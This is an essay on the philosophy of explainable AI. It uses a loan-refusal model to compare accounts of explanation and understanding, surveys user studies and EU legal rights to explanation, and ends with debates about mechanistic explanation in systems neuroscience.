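In *Against understanding (as a condition on explanation)*, Skow objects that the link between explanation and understanding doesn't help us judge theories of explanation. The link might mean that knowing the answer to a why-question is enough for understanding, which Skow thinks is false. Or it might mean that the audience always comes to understand when someone performs the act of explaining. That would be no use in judging a theory of explanation, which is only supposed to specify what counts as an answer to a why-question.

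Many researchers in explainable AI want to know whether the audience will understand, so the link between explanation and understanding has some use for them. But Skow's distinction still matters. Before the lender can write a letter that makes the applicant understand the refusal, it has to find out why the model refused her, and it can't learn how to do that from a definition of successful communication.

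### What explainable AI would be trying to do

If Wilkenfeld is right, the goal of explainable AI is to improve people's understanding of a model or its outputs, with whatever representation works. A diagram, an example or a simplified model could meet that goal, but a true and complete account that nobody learns from would not. Success would depend on the audience, since the same letter about a decision may help a developer understand it but confuse an applicant.

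Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, also treat understanding as the goal, and they distinguish kinds of it that call for different tests. *Comprehension* is knowing that something is the case, and *enabledness* is knowing how to do or decide something. Either can be shallow or deep. In the loan case, the distinctions might look like this:

| | Shallow | Deep |
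|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | She knows that savings would have got her the loan | She knows that the model considers income and savings only if there is no earlier default |
| Enabledness | She can follow the advice to save | She can plan her finances so that she doesn't default while saving |

Buschmeier and colleagues don't assume that deeper understanding is always better. A person who only needs to know which button to press may find a long explanation annoying.

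A researcher could measure comprehension with one of the tests Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed, by asking the applicant to use the explanation to predict the model's decisions about other people. The researcher would also need a comparison group who had seen no explanation, because some people will do well by guessing. The lender's model refuses five of the eight possible applicants, so someone who has learned nothing can get five right by answering "refused" every time.

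The result depends heavily on which cases we test. Suppose we give the applicant the surrogate that ignores earlier defaults. If she applies it to all eight people, she will also get five right, and she will seem to have learned nothing. But if we test her only on the four people with no earlier default, she will get all four right, while someone who always answers "refused" will get one. A single score would hide the fact that she understands the model well for people like herself and badly for everyone else.

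Asking people whether they understand is easier, but their answers may be poor evidence that they do. In one study Páez mentions, 100 non-experts judged decision trees more understandable than lists of rules. In another, 51 graduate business students solved credit-scoring problems using models in several formats. They were more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables than with trees or rules. Only the second study tested whether people could use the models, and Páez notes that its models were extremely simple.

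### The satisfying letter

Suppose the lender writes to our applicant that the model refused her because her employment history was too unstable. The model has no information about her employment. But she changed jobs last year, so the letter makes sense to her, and she stops asking questions. If a researcher asked whether she understood the decision, she might well say yes.

This case is a problem for anyone who judges explanations by how well they satisfy people. Martens and colleagues use much the same example of an explanation that doesn't match the model, and warn that convincing explanations can create an illusion of understanding. Hindsight can make the illusion worse, because people who have read an explanation may wrongly believe they could have predicted the output, and our applicant might even remember worrying about her employment record.

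People overestimate their understanding of much simpler things. *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, by Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld, describes experiments on the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people thought they knew how devices such as helicopters and flush toilets work better than they did. One suggestion is that they mistake knowing what a device does for knowing how it does it. Consistent with this, Alter and colleagues found that the illusion was larger when people were thinking more abstractly.

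In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested how explanations affected people's performance. They asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of apartments in New York with the help of a model. The model made the same predictions for everyone, but people saw either two or eight features of each apartment, and only some saw how the model calculated its prices. Those who saw the workings of a model with two features were better at predicting what price it would give, but they didn't follow its advice more closely when that would have helped them. People who saw the workings were also worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake. The researchers suspected that they had too much information to deal with.

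In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues had people do three kinds of task, including judging whether a review was positive, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. People and the system did better together than either did alone, but they did no better when the system also gave explanations. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendations, whether or not these were correct.

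Both studies show why a researcher can't rely on a favourable reaction to an explanation, though neither was mainly about how well people *thought* they understood. Explanations that make people accept wrong recommendations as readily as right ones persuade people without helping them to judge. The apartment study also shows that a person can pass one test of understanding, predicting the price a model will give, and fail another, noticing that the price is absurd.

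### Do Wilkenfeld's qualifications exclude the letter?

At first sight, they don't. The applicant reads the letter in normal circumstances, without distraction or magic, and believes what it says because she read it there. If she has gained understanding, she has done so in the ordinary way.

So the defender of the functional account must deny that she has gained any understanding. This is easy if understanding is more than a feeling. But requiring her to be able to manipulate a representation of the decision would not rule her out, because she can do this fluently. She will say at once that she would have got the loan if she had kept her old job, but she is wrong, since the model would still have rejected her application. Understanding must therefore involve getting at least some of these answers right.

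Wilkenfeld's definition doesn't explicitly require an explanation to be true, but he suggests that a representation may have to be accurate in some way to count as a representation at all. He also notes that our intuitions about false theories are mixed. We might still call a theory we know to be false an explanation, though a bad one, because it would account for the facts if it were true. But we wouldn't say that someone who offered it had explained anything. By this standard, the lender's letter contains a bad explanation, but the lender has not explained the refusal.

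This answers the objection, but it also makes the functional account less distinct from the theories that require truth. On either view, the lender failed. But a defender of the functional account requires only as much truth as the audience needs in order to understand, and so can accept a useful surrogate with known faults.

Correct predictions aren't always enough, though. The two small networks we compared earlier, A and B, make the same decisions about all eight applicants but compute them differently, so a developer who mistakes one for the other will pass any test that covers only decisions.

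We could expose her mistake by asking what would happen if she switched off the first hidden neuron. Network A approves people only when that neuron responds, so it would refuse everybody. Network B would still approve people who have savings and no default, because its other neuron would respond to them. Someone can ignore this difference when trying to understand the decisions, but not when trying to repair the network, so a researcher needs to choose tests that match what people are supposed to understand.

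### Understanding what something is for

Knowing how a network behaves without knowing how it works inside resembles what psychologists call functional understanding. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld contrast this with *mechanistic* understanding, which relies on parts, processes and immediate causes. The mechanistic explanation for an alarm clock's beep is that a circuit has connected its buzzer to a power source, while the functional explanation is that the beep is meant to wake its owner. Similarly, a fawn has white spots mechanistically because of its genes and its development in the womb, and functionally because the spots hide it from predators on sunlit ground.

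Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld argue that explanations in terms of purpose are also causal, even though they seem to explain things by their effects. Fawns have spots today partly because spots helped earlier fawns to survive. Such an explanation requires us to assume less about how the causes work. We can know that an alarm clock is supposed to wake its owner, and predict what will happen when we set it, without knowing whether it is electronic or pneumatic.

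An experiment by Lombrozo and Gwynne, published in 2014, suggests that the two kinds of explanation lead people to draw different conclusions about new cases. Some participants read about an imaginary plant, the narp. They learned that a gene called XP2 causes its speckled pattern, and that the pattern attracts butterflies, which help with pollination. The experimenters asked them to explain in a sentence why narps are speckled. The question was deliberately ambiguous, so people could mention the gene, the butterflies or both.

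The participants then learned something new about the narp's speckles, for instance that they are high in contrast. The experimenters described other speckled plants, one with the same gene and one that also attracts butterflies, and asked whether their speckles would be high in contrast too. People who had mentioned the butterflies were more likely than others to say yes for the plant that attracts butterflies, and less likely to say yes for the plant with the same gene. The tendency to rely on shared functions appeared for man-made objects as well as living things.

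Since people chose their own explanations, the experiment doesn't prove that explaining the speckles by their purpose changed how anyone reasoned. People who already cared about purposes may have explained and reasoned as they did because of that interest. But Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld cite similar results from studies in which the experimenters supplied the explanation.

They are fairly confident that functional and mechanistic understanding have different objects. They are less sure that the two are different *kinds* of understanding, since a person can know about geometry and statistics without having two kinds of knowledge. They think the two might differ in kind mainly because functional understanding gives us a standard for judging a thing. If we know that a clock is for waking people, we can tell whether it is a good one, but we can't tell this from a description of its circuits alone.

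These results suggest a risk for users of AI. A manager who thinks of the lender's network as a device for finding people who will repay may expect another network built for the same purpose to behave the same way. But the other network may have been trained on different records, and if those contained no earlier defaults, an applicant's earlier defaults may have no effect on its predictions.

### Is it enough for explainable AI?

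Páez thinks many popular methods provide only functional understanding. LIME is one example, because it never examines the model's internal calculation. He compares relying on such understanding to trusting an oracle "without understanding its mysterious ways".

This stretches the psychologists' term. A person could know that the model approves people with savings without knowing what the model is for, or the reverse. But neither kind of knowledge requires knowing the mechanism, which is what Páez objects to.

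One of his objections is that the data may change after training, which researchers call *dataset shift*. Suppose that in the lender's records, people with savings usually repaid because they had steady jobs. Then the government gives every adult a small savings account. The model keeps approving people with savings, but the lender can no longer infer much about them from their savings. According to Páez, we can't be confident that a model has learned patterns that will last unless we have some grasp of how it works.

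The developer could know what every neuron does and still not know that savings had stopped predicting repayment, because that is a fact about borrowers. But someone who had studied only the model's inputs and outputs, and learned from them that it relies on savings, would have good reason to worry when she heard about the new accounts.

Páez is more convincing about changes that bring in new kinds of input. If a lender that uses a large neural network starts receiving applications from another country, some will combine features in ways nobody has tested. A developer who knew how the network works could predict its decisions on these applications better than one who had only past test results.

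His other main objection is that when a model makes an unexpected decision that harms someone, we can't decide who is at fault if all we know is how accurate the model has been in the past. We need to know why it made this decision.

Input-output methods can reveal more than a model's past accuracy. If a lender's model uses applicants' sex, an auditor can change a rejected woman's recorded sex, run the model again and see that it now approves her. This may be enough to hold the lender responsible for the decision. It wouldn't show whether the cause was a developer's coding mistake, biased training data or a faulty chip that altered a weight. To blame its supplier, the lender would need someone to examine how the model was built and what happened inside it.

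Páez also worries that researchers who aim for functional understanding will tailor explanations to what users like and make them too simple. But an account of a mechanism can also be too simple. The best protection is to test what people can do with an explanation, whatever it describes.

Páez himself thinks functional understanding is enough for some uses, such as Amazon's book recommendations and Netflix's film suggestions. Both the company and its customers may be happy with a rule like "If you liked *x*, you might like *y*", because finding out more would not be worth the effort. A customer who gets a bad book recommendation finds out within a chapter or two and loses little.

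The argument extends to some more serious uses. An engineer who has tried every possible input to a small controller knows what it will output in each case, and as long as it keeps working she may have no reason to ask how it works. The argument is weaker when there are too many inputs to try, when mistakes take years to show up, or when the person harmed by them did not choose to rely on the system. All three conditions hold for a large lender's network. Even for film recommendations, Páez makes an exception for the developer, who will have to look for a mechanism if customers suddenly start getting films they hate.

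## Does the right explanation depend on who asks and why?

Some philosophers base a theory of explainable AI on differences like the one between a film service's customers and its developer. Zednik lists the people who deal with a system, identifies the question each one needs answered, and judges explanation methods by the questions they can answer.

### Six roles and four questions

The list comes from *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018), which distinguishes six roles. The right-hand column gives the question Zednik assigns to each role.

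| Role | In the loan case | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | the engineers who built the model | how and where |
| Operator | the teller who enters the application | what |
| Executor | the back-office employee who decides on the loan | why |
| Decision-subject | the applicant | why |
| Data-subject | past borrowers whose records trained the model | why |
| Examiner | an auditor or regulator | why |

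One person can have several roles. A driver who uses a route-planning app is its operator, executor and decision-subject. The roles can also be hard to assign. Tomsett and colleagues debated whether the doctor or the patient is the executor when a system recommends a treatment.

The four questions come from the neuroscientist David Marr, who proposed three levels for analysing anything that processes information. At the *computational* level, we ask what the system does and why. Zednik takes a what-question to be about the function from inputs to outputs, so we answer it by giving the lender's decision for each combination of income, savings and earlier default. We answer a why-question by relating that function to the world, for example by showing that people with no savings and a low income repay less often, and that the model's rule follows this pattern.

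The *algorithmic* level concerns how the system gets from input to output. Zednik imagines a lender's network that combines its inputs into categories of its own, one of which roughly matches "foolhardy". An engineer who wanted to change the network's behaviour would benefit from finding these categories. The *implementational* level concerns where in the hardware this happens. That matters mostly to engineers, but a past borrower might want to know which country holds her data.

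Most of the people listed in the table ask why-questions, so Zednik concludes that making a system transparent to them requires examining its environment rather than its inner workings.

This matching is too neat, though, because the same person can need different questions answered for different purposes. If the lender tells our applicant that she would have been approved if she had savings, it has described the model's output for another input, which answers a what-question. That may be all she needs to apply again. But she needs an answer to the why-question if she wants to argue that savings are a poor predictor of repayment. Zednik himself first assigns examiners a why-question, but in his conclusion he assigns them how-questions too.

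*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises the use of roles more generally, arguing that they are too coarse and too static, and that they fail to separate what people know from what they need. An auditor may want the same detail about individual features as a developer, without having the developer's training. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, found that needs in industry also change between planning, building and deploying a model. A person's role is a fair guide to what they will probably ask, but we still have to find out their actual question.

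### Grading the methods

Heatmaps mark the parts of an input that contributed most to the output. One way to make them is layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output, dividing responsibility for each layer's activity among the neurons in the layer before, until every pixel has a share. Zednik thinks heatmaps answer what-questions in useful detail. If a risk score looks absurd, a bank teller can first check the inputs that contributed most, and may find that she typed a date of birth in the wrong format. A hacker could use the same information to find a small change that fools the model.

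A heatmap answers a why-question only if the marked pixels together look like something we recognise. When a network reads a handwritten 2, for example, the marked pixels may form a 2. Zednik retells a probably apocryphal story about a network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks by the weather, because the friendly ones in its training photographs all stood in sunshine. A heatmap would have marked the sky, which would matter to a commander deciding whether to fire. But networks often use patterns that nobody has a name for. Zednik suggests LIME for these cases because its linear approximation of the model is easier to read, though he warns that the approximation covers few inputs and may misrepresent the model. LIME may not help, however, because it scores features that somebody chose for their readability.

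To answer how-questions, we need methods that examine the inside of a network. One method is to look for *feature-detectors*. A group of neurons is a feature-detector if it responds reliably to a feature, no other group responds to that feature in the same way, and the group has a significant effect on the output. Bau and colleagues found such groups in a network that generates pictures of churches. When they switched off the group for trees, the trees disappeared from the pictures. They removed unwanted textures in the same way. Zednik values this method because creators can use it to repair a network. If particular pieces of hardware implement the neurons, the method also answers the where-question.

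Many networks spread a representation over a whole layer, so there is no small group of neurons to find. Hupkes and colleagues studied networks that read expressions such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) from left to right and evaluate them. Such a network might work out the innermost bracket first, and would then hold 2 − 3 = −1 after reading the 3. Or it might keep a running total, flipping signs where needed, and would then hold 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. To find out which, they used a second network, called a *diagnostic classifier*, to read a value off the first network's hidden neurons. The values fitted the running total better.

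Diagnostic classifiers provide evidence about how a network works, but researchers can only use them to test strategies they have already thought of. Zednik adds that it isn't clear how anyone could use a diagnostic classifier to change what the network does.

### Starting from the purpose

Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the same person in the same role can want different explanations. A loan applicant interested in machine learning may ask both why the lender's model rejected her application and how the network works. He therefore wants researchers to specify a *topic* (what they are explaining), a *stakeholder* (to whom) and a *goal* (why) before they choose an *instrument*, such as LIME. The choice follows the general principle of rationality that we ought to adopt a means if and only if it furthers our end.

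In practice, we start with the goal and choose an explanation that serves it. If the applicant wants to contest the refusal, she needs to know how her inputs led to the output, and she can learn this from a counterfactual explanation. If she wants a different result next time, Buchholz thinks counterfactuals are the wrong tool, because they ignore how changing one thing in her life will affect others. For example, she might build up savings by defaulting on another loan.

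That verdict seems too strict. "You would have been approved with savings" is good advice for applicants who can save without side effects, but poor advice for others. An instrument can serve a goal more or less well, and the "if and only if" in the principle doesn't allow for such degrees.

Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, define explainability relative to a purpose. They start from Wilkenfeld's idea that explanations are whatever produces understanding, and they take understanding to be the ability to draw the inferences that some purpose requires. In one example, a man understands his fridge well enough to keep food fresh but not to repair it. On their view, a system is explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give the audience the information it needs to draw the inferences the purpose requires.

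An explanation's purpose depends on the conversation in which people are judging it, and need not be the audience's own. A regulator may insist that applicants be able to challenge refusals, even if most applicants only want the money. Nyrup and Robinson see this as an advantage over accounts like Zednik's, which they read as starting from what the audience wants to know.

### A model that predicts recovery from a coma

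Their main example is a model that predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness after a brain injury will recover within a year. Song and colleagues developed it for a military hospital in Beijing. On new patients, including some from a hospital in Guangzhou, it was right 88% of the time. Eight of these patients regained consciousness, and the model had predicted seven of the recoveries, although doctors had scored the patients low enough that their families could legally withdraw life support.

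The model adds up nine weighted features, such as the patient's age and the activity of certain brain areas. Song and colleagues call it interpretable, and Rudin recommends simple models like it. Nyrup and Robinson argue that whether it is explainable depends on which of three things people want to do.

- **Further research.** Neuroscientists can see which brain areas the model relies on and compare them with earlier findings. For them it is highly explainable.
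- **Deployment.** A doctor must decide whether to use the model at a hospital with a different population, without waiting for new tests. Childhood poverty, depression and antidepressants can all affect activity in one of the brain networks the model relies on, and nobody knows whether they would upset its predictions. For her it is only partly explainable.
- **Clinical reasoning.** Suppose the model predicts that a patient won't recover, but a blood test for some enzyme suggests she will. To weigh the two, a doctor needs to know whether the enzyme comes from the same brain activity that the model measures. If it does, the blood test adds less than it seems to. Doctors also need practice in working with the model, which no written explanation can replace.

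In the last two cases, we lack knowledge about brains, and we could still lack it even if we knew everything about the model. Sullivan found something similar with networks whose link to the world is uncertain.

One might doubt that this is a lack of explainability, because a hospital that asked experts in explainable AI to fix it would be asking the wrong people. Nyrup and Robinson partly accept this objection. They say that their definition identifies what an audience needs to know, and that providing that information might not count as explaining the system. But then calling a model unexplainable may mean only that we don't know enough to use it safely, which is also true of many drugs.

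### Sorting explanations by what people can change

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, classifies explanations by the interventions they make possible. The theory builds on Woodward's account of causes and adds a social level to Marr's three, because a model in use also fills a role in society, such as deciding who gets a loan. There are four kinds of explanation:

| | Particular | General |
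|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | *Diagnostic*: what in the model led to this output | *Expectation*: how the model can be relied on to behave |
| Social | *Explication*: what makes an output understandable to this person | *Role*: whether the model is fit for the job it has |

If the lender's model refuses good customers, a diagnostic explanation may show which part to change. If the model works as designed but nobody has the authority to correct its mistakes, the lender should change its procedures, and it needs a role explanation to see this. Yao compares diagnostics to an aeroplane's flight recorder. Investigators begin with the recording, but they must also examine the pilots, the maintenance crews and the regulations before recommending how to prevent another crash.

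The classification is a useful reminder that the fault may lie outside the model, but it is less useful for classifying particular methods. Yao counts LIME and Shapley values as diagnostic, along with other methods meant to expose mechanisms inside the model. Yet LIME and Shapley scores only show a developer which inputs to change, and she can't change an applicant's income. She would have to look beyond these scores to repair the network.

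### Is it enough to justify the decision?

In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli considers only one purpose, judging whether a decision was justified. He argues that an account of the system can often serve this purpose without being complete or even faithful to its workings.

When a city council bans tall buildings, we want to know what the councillors believed and what they were trying to achieve, not what was happening in their brains. We might learn, for instance, that they thought the ban would protect the parks. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of interpreting behaviour the *intentional stance*, and he thinks we can take it towards a chess computer as well as a person. Zerilli proposes that we take it towards neural networks. He claims that we can predict their behaviour more easily if we treat what they have learned as a set of beliefs, though he doesn't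 claim that they literally have beliefs.

An explanation of this kind has to be brief enough to understand, and it must let us predict the system's outputs much better than chance. For the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them, the explanation "It believes that snow indicates a wolf" is enough for us to reject its reasoning, since snow isn't a property of wolves. Similarly, anyone with ordinary knowledge of lending could assess the decision to refuse our applicant if told that the system believes people with neither income nor savings tend not to repay.

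Zerilli also appeals to fairness between humans and machines. If we accept such explanations from a loan officer, whose brain is at least as hard to understand as a network, we should accept them from a network that does her job. But we can question a loan officer about her reasons, and she usually decides a small share of a bank's cases. A network may decide all of them, so one bad reason can do far more harm.

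He allows exceptions. We need a deeper account when a system malfunctions or someone wants to improve it. We may also know a system's reasons but be unable to judge them, because the system relies on a correlation nobody can make sense of.

A harder case is a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race. Zerilli says that an explanation citing race would be somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicted the scores accurately. It would hardly satisfy an auditor, who has to know whether the model uses race itself or other features that disadvantage some races, since the remedies differ. A developer could not fix this model by deleting race from the inputs, because race is not one of them.

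### The applicant, the developer and the auditor

On all these views, the people involved in the refused loan need different things. The applicant needs an account of the *decision*, namely that she had neither a high income nor savings, and that savings would have been enough if she kept her record clean. To contest the refusal, she also needs some reason to think the rule is good or bad.

The developer needs an account of the *model*, including its internal workings, to tell network A from network B. The auditor needs an account of how the model treats all eight kinds of applicant. She also needs to know who these applicants are, because a rule about earlier defaults may exclude far more men than women, or the reverse.

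An explanation that helps one of these people can harm another. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may fear that applicants will game a system they understand. Suppose 100 applicants have savings, a low income and no past default, and 90 of them will repay. Another 50 are the same except that they have no savings, and only 30 of them would repay. The model approves the 100, and 10% default. Now the lender tells the other 50 that savings would have got them the loan. Each borrows money from a relative, keeps it in an account for a week and gives it back. The model approves all 150, of whom 120 repay, so the default rate doubles to 20%. If the lender then raises its interest rate, the applicants who really had savings will pay more for their loans.

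An explanation could also harm past borrowers. Telling the applicant "You resemble these three people, who all defaulted" might help her understand the refusal, but it could reveal their finances.

Buchholz says that we ought, in principle, to adopt an instrument that furthers the end even if privacy or trade secrets stop us from using it. He means "ought" in an epistemic sense, so he isn't recommending that the lender publish anyone's file. But the lender still has to decide what to tell people, which means weighing one person's purpose against another's. Nyrup and Robinson acknowledge that their framework doesn't settle such conflicts, but they think it is valuable because it forces people to state them.

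### One problem or many?

Zednik suggests that there may be many Black Box Problems instead of one. A critic could reply that "explainable AI" then names a collection of unrelated tasks, and that we would do better to drop the term and talk about safety or discrimination directly.

Nyrup and Robinson answer that a word can have one meaning and still depend on context. A man of 180 centimetres may be tall for a miner and short for a basketball player, but once we choose the standard, whether he is tall is an objective matter. Likewise, once we specify an audience and a purpose, it is an objective matter whether an explanation enables that audience to draw the inferences it needs.

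This is a good defence of the word but a weaker one of the field. We can use the same tape measure for miners and basketball players, but we can't find out whether developers can find a bug by testing whether applicants can predict their next result. Buchholz thinks the field is united by a shared method of finding means to given ends, but engineering in general shares that method.

Another worry is that if the quality of an explanation depends only on its purpose, anything could be a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson imagine a model that predicts a patient won't wake from a coma. If the only purpose were to give relatives who believe in astrology a coherent story, an astrological explanation would be a good one. They accept this, but point out that we nearly always want the story to be true as well. When someone doesn't, Nyrup and Robinson think the best criticism is ethical, since a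 story chosen only to comfort people may manipulate them.

The same reply applies to the lender that blames an applicant's employment history to stop her asking questions. We can object to the lender's purpose, but we can also object that what it says about the model is false, whatever anyone's purpose. Who is asking, and why, determines which facts belong in the explanation. The applicant, the developer and the auditor need different facts about the lender's model, but what is true of the model is the same for all three.

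### What the law requires

A lender has its own reasons for preferring some explanations to others, so the law can't let the lender alone decide what an explanation is for. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". When Zednik was writing, lawyers disputed whether this was a right to an explanation. He suggested that "logic" should mean the regularities a model has learned about the world. Buchholz complained that the GDPR doesn't specify what people are meant to learn from the transparency it requires.

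In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of the question of what explanation a person is owed for an automated decision (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found that her credit wasn't good enough. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to get this result from her personal data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much different data about her would have changed the result.

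She is therefore owed an account of the decision, and something close to a counterfactual explanation may be enough. The word "actually" rules out a plausible story that doesn't match what the system did. It is less clear how much our loan applicant could demand. Her clean record made no difference to the refusal, but the procedure includes a check for earlier defaults, and she would need to know about that check to plan her next application.

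The Court also ruled that a company can't refuse to explain merely by claiming trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the applicant may see. A judge or official may therefore see an account of the model that the applicant never gets.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a further right to an explanation where other EU law doesn't already provide one. It applies to decisions based on most of the AI uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, if they significantly affect a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask whoever used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of its role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This is again an explanation of the decision, in which the model is one contributor. If a loan officer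 considered the model's score along with a letter from the applicant's employer, the lender has to explain what part the score played.

It is uncertain when people can start using this right. Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published that month by The National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027, which covers listed uses such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028. Article 86 is not in the chapter that sets out those duties, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so an applicant may not be able to rely on it before December 2027.

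The Act treats regulators differently. Yao describes the technical documentation that the 2021 draft required for high-risk systems, which gives an account of the model, including what the system is designed to optimise and how its developers measured its accuracy. An applicant who gets only an account of the decision usually can't check it against the model, so if the lender's letter is false, she may have to depend on a regulator to find out.

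## What counts as an explanation in systems neuroscience?

Regulators can ask a lender for its model and records of how the lender built it, but neuroscientists have no such records for a brain. Systems neuroscience studies how circuits and populations of neurons produce perception and behaviour, such as how the visual part of the brain recognises a face or how the motor cortex helps direct a hand to a cup. Researchers in this field also disagree about what would count as a successful explanation, and philosophers have studied these disagreements closely.

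### Tuning, lesions, stimulation and decoding

Neurons send signals mostly as brief electrical pulses, or "spikes". A *tuning curve* plots how often a neuron fires against some property of a stimulus or a movement. The "simple cells" of the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, are a standard example of tuned neurons. In the textbook model, a simple cell adds up the light falling on one small region of the visual field, subtracts the light falling on neighbouring regions, and fires if the result is positive. Suppose a cell covers three vertical strips, weighting the middle one by 2 and the others by −1 each. A bright vertical bar on the middle strip gives 2. A horizontal bar covers all three strips equally and gives 0, as does uniform light, so the cell is tuned to vertical bars.

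Neuroscientists also damage part of a brain and see what the animal can no longer do, or they switch neurons on and off in a healthy brain. With optogenetics, they genetically modify neurons so that light controls them. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, by Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, describes a study of mice in which the activity of certain cells deep in the brain correlated with how vigorously the animals moved. When the researchers suppressed these cells with light, the mice moved less vigorously.

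*Decoding* means working out from the spikes what an animal sees or intends. *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2020) uses a simple decoder for the motor cortex, dating from 1986, as a case study. The decoder adds up the directions of movement that the neurons prefer, giving each neuron more weight the faster it fires. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires 10 times a second and one that prefers "left" fires 3 times, the decoder moves a cursor mostly down and a little to the left. Engineers have used decoders like this to let people control robotic limbs.

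Scientists can easily conclude too much from such evidence. A lesion that stops a rat from running a maze may have affected its memory, its eyesight or its motivation. A scientist who can decode an intention from some neurons hasn't shown that the rest of the brain uses that information. "Mirror neurons" in monkeys fire both when a monkey achieves some goal and when it watches another monkey do so, and some researchers inferred that these neurons let the monkey understand the other's intention. Krakauer and colleagues object that nobody had run a separate behavioural experiment to show that the monkey understood anything.

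### Mechanisms

Many philosophers of neuroscience think such findings help explain something only if they help describe a mechanism. In an influential 2000 paper, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver characterised mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one.

Their followers' favourite example is the nerve impulse. A resting neuron is negatively charged on the inside. When incoming signals raise the voltage far enough, sodium channels in the membrane open and positively charged sodium ions flow in, which raises the voltage further and opens more channels. Potassium channels open more slowly, and potassium ions then flow out and bring the voltage back down. This account describes the parts (channels, ions and membrane), what they do, and how their timing and position fit together. It shows that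 the voltage rises before it falls because the sodium channels open faster.

An explanation of this kind is *constitutive*, because it describes what is going on in the thing we want to explain. An *etiological* explanation traces the causes that led to that thing, as when we explain someone's flu by her exposure to a virus. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, agrees with Craver that when neuroscientists talk of mechanisms, they usually mean constitutive ones.

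Mechanists insist that good predictions are not enough. In *Towards a common theory of explanation for artificial and biological intelligence*, Thompson illustrates this with Balmer's formula for the light that hydrogen gives off. Balmer knew the wavelengths of four visible lines and found by trial and error that they fit

wavelength = 364.5 nanometres × *n*² / (*n*² − 4)

for *n* = 3, 4, 5 and 6. With *n* = 3, for example, we get 656 nanometres, which is the red line. The formula also correctly predicted lines outside the visible range. But nothing in it corresponded to anything in a hydrogen atom, and it gave no reason why the lines fall where they do.

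David Kaplan and Craver turned this idea into a requirement on models of the brain, which they called model-to-mechanism mapping, or "3M". The variables in an explanatory model must correspond to identifiable parts or features of the mechanism, and the causal relations between the variables must correspond to what those parts do to one another. Balmer's formula would fail an equivalent test for atoms. The equations that Hodgkin and Huxley published in 1952 for the nerve impulse would also have failed at first. The equations predicted the impulse's properties well, but Hodgkin and Huxley themselves pointed out that the equations lacked a physical basis.

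### Explaining without the parts

Robert Cummins proposed a different model of explanation. He thought psychologists explain a capacity, such as seeing depth or learning a language, by breaking it down into simpler ones. His example is an assembly line, which can make a complicated product because each worker can do one simple task and the tasks come in the right order. We can explain the line's capacity this way without knowing whether the workers are people or robots. Philosophers call this kind of explanation *functional analysis*.

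Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver replied in 2011 that a functional analysis is a "mechanism sketch", an incomplete description of a mechanism. It describes how a system could have a capacity, but scientists still have to find the parts responsible before they know how the system actually has it. Defenders of functional analysis answer that explanations cover more systems when they leave out physical details.

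The two small loan networks from earlier give us two functional analyses of the same capacity. Network A has a separate neuron for earlier defaults, while neither of network B's hidden neurons responds to anyone with a default. Piccinini and Craver are right that we need evidence about the parts to choose between these analyses. But once we have recorded enough from the hidden neurons to know that a network is of type A, it isn't clear that describing the voltages in the chip as well would explain its decisions any better.

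Some neuroscientists explain a neuron's behaviour by showing that it is a good design. Neighbouring points in a natural scene usually have similar brightness, so if each cell signalled the brightness of one point, it would mostly duplicate its neighbours' signals. A simple cell that subtracts the surrounding brightness fires little in uniform regions and more at edges, so the brain can represent a scene with relatively few active cells. Chirimuuta calls this an *efficient coding* explanation. It explains why neurons compute this function and not another.

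Others explain behaviour by how a system's state changes over time. *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* gives the example of wagging both index fingers at once, which people can do steadily either in step or exactly out of step. If φ is the difference in phase between the fingers, a standard model is

dφ/dt = −*a* sin φ − 2*b* sin 2φ

When the fingers are in step, φ is 0, and after a small disturbance both terms push it back to 0. When they are exactly out of step, φ is 180°. After a small disturbance, the first term then pushes it further away and the second pushes it back, so it returns to 180° only if *b* is more than a quarter of *a*. Since *b*/*a* falls as the fingers speed up, the equation correctly predicts, without representing any neurons, that people who start out of step will eventually fall into step.

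Researchers who apply this approach to the motor cortex describe how the activity of a whole population of neurons changes over time, and some of them doubt that individual neurons there represent anything. A model can also explain why very different neurons behave alike. Thompson takes an example from the philosopher Lauren Ross, in which neurons with different molecular make-up respond to increasing current in the same characteristic way. Mathematicians can show why by reducing the models of all these neurons to one simple model. Including the details of any particular cell's channels would obscure this explanation.

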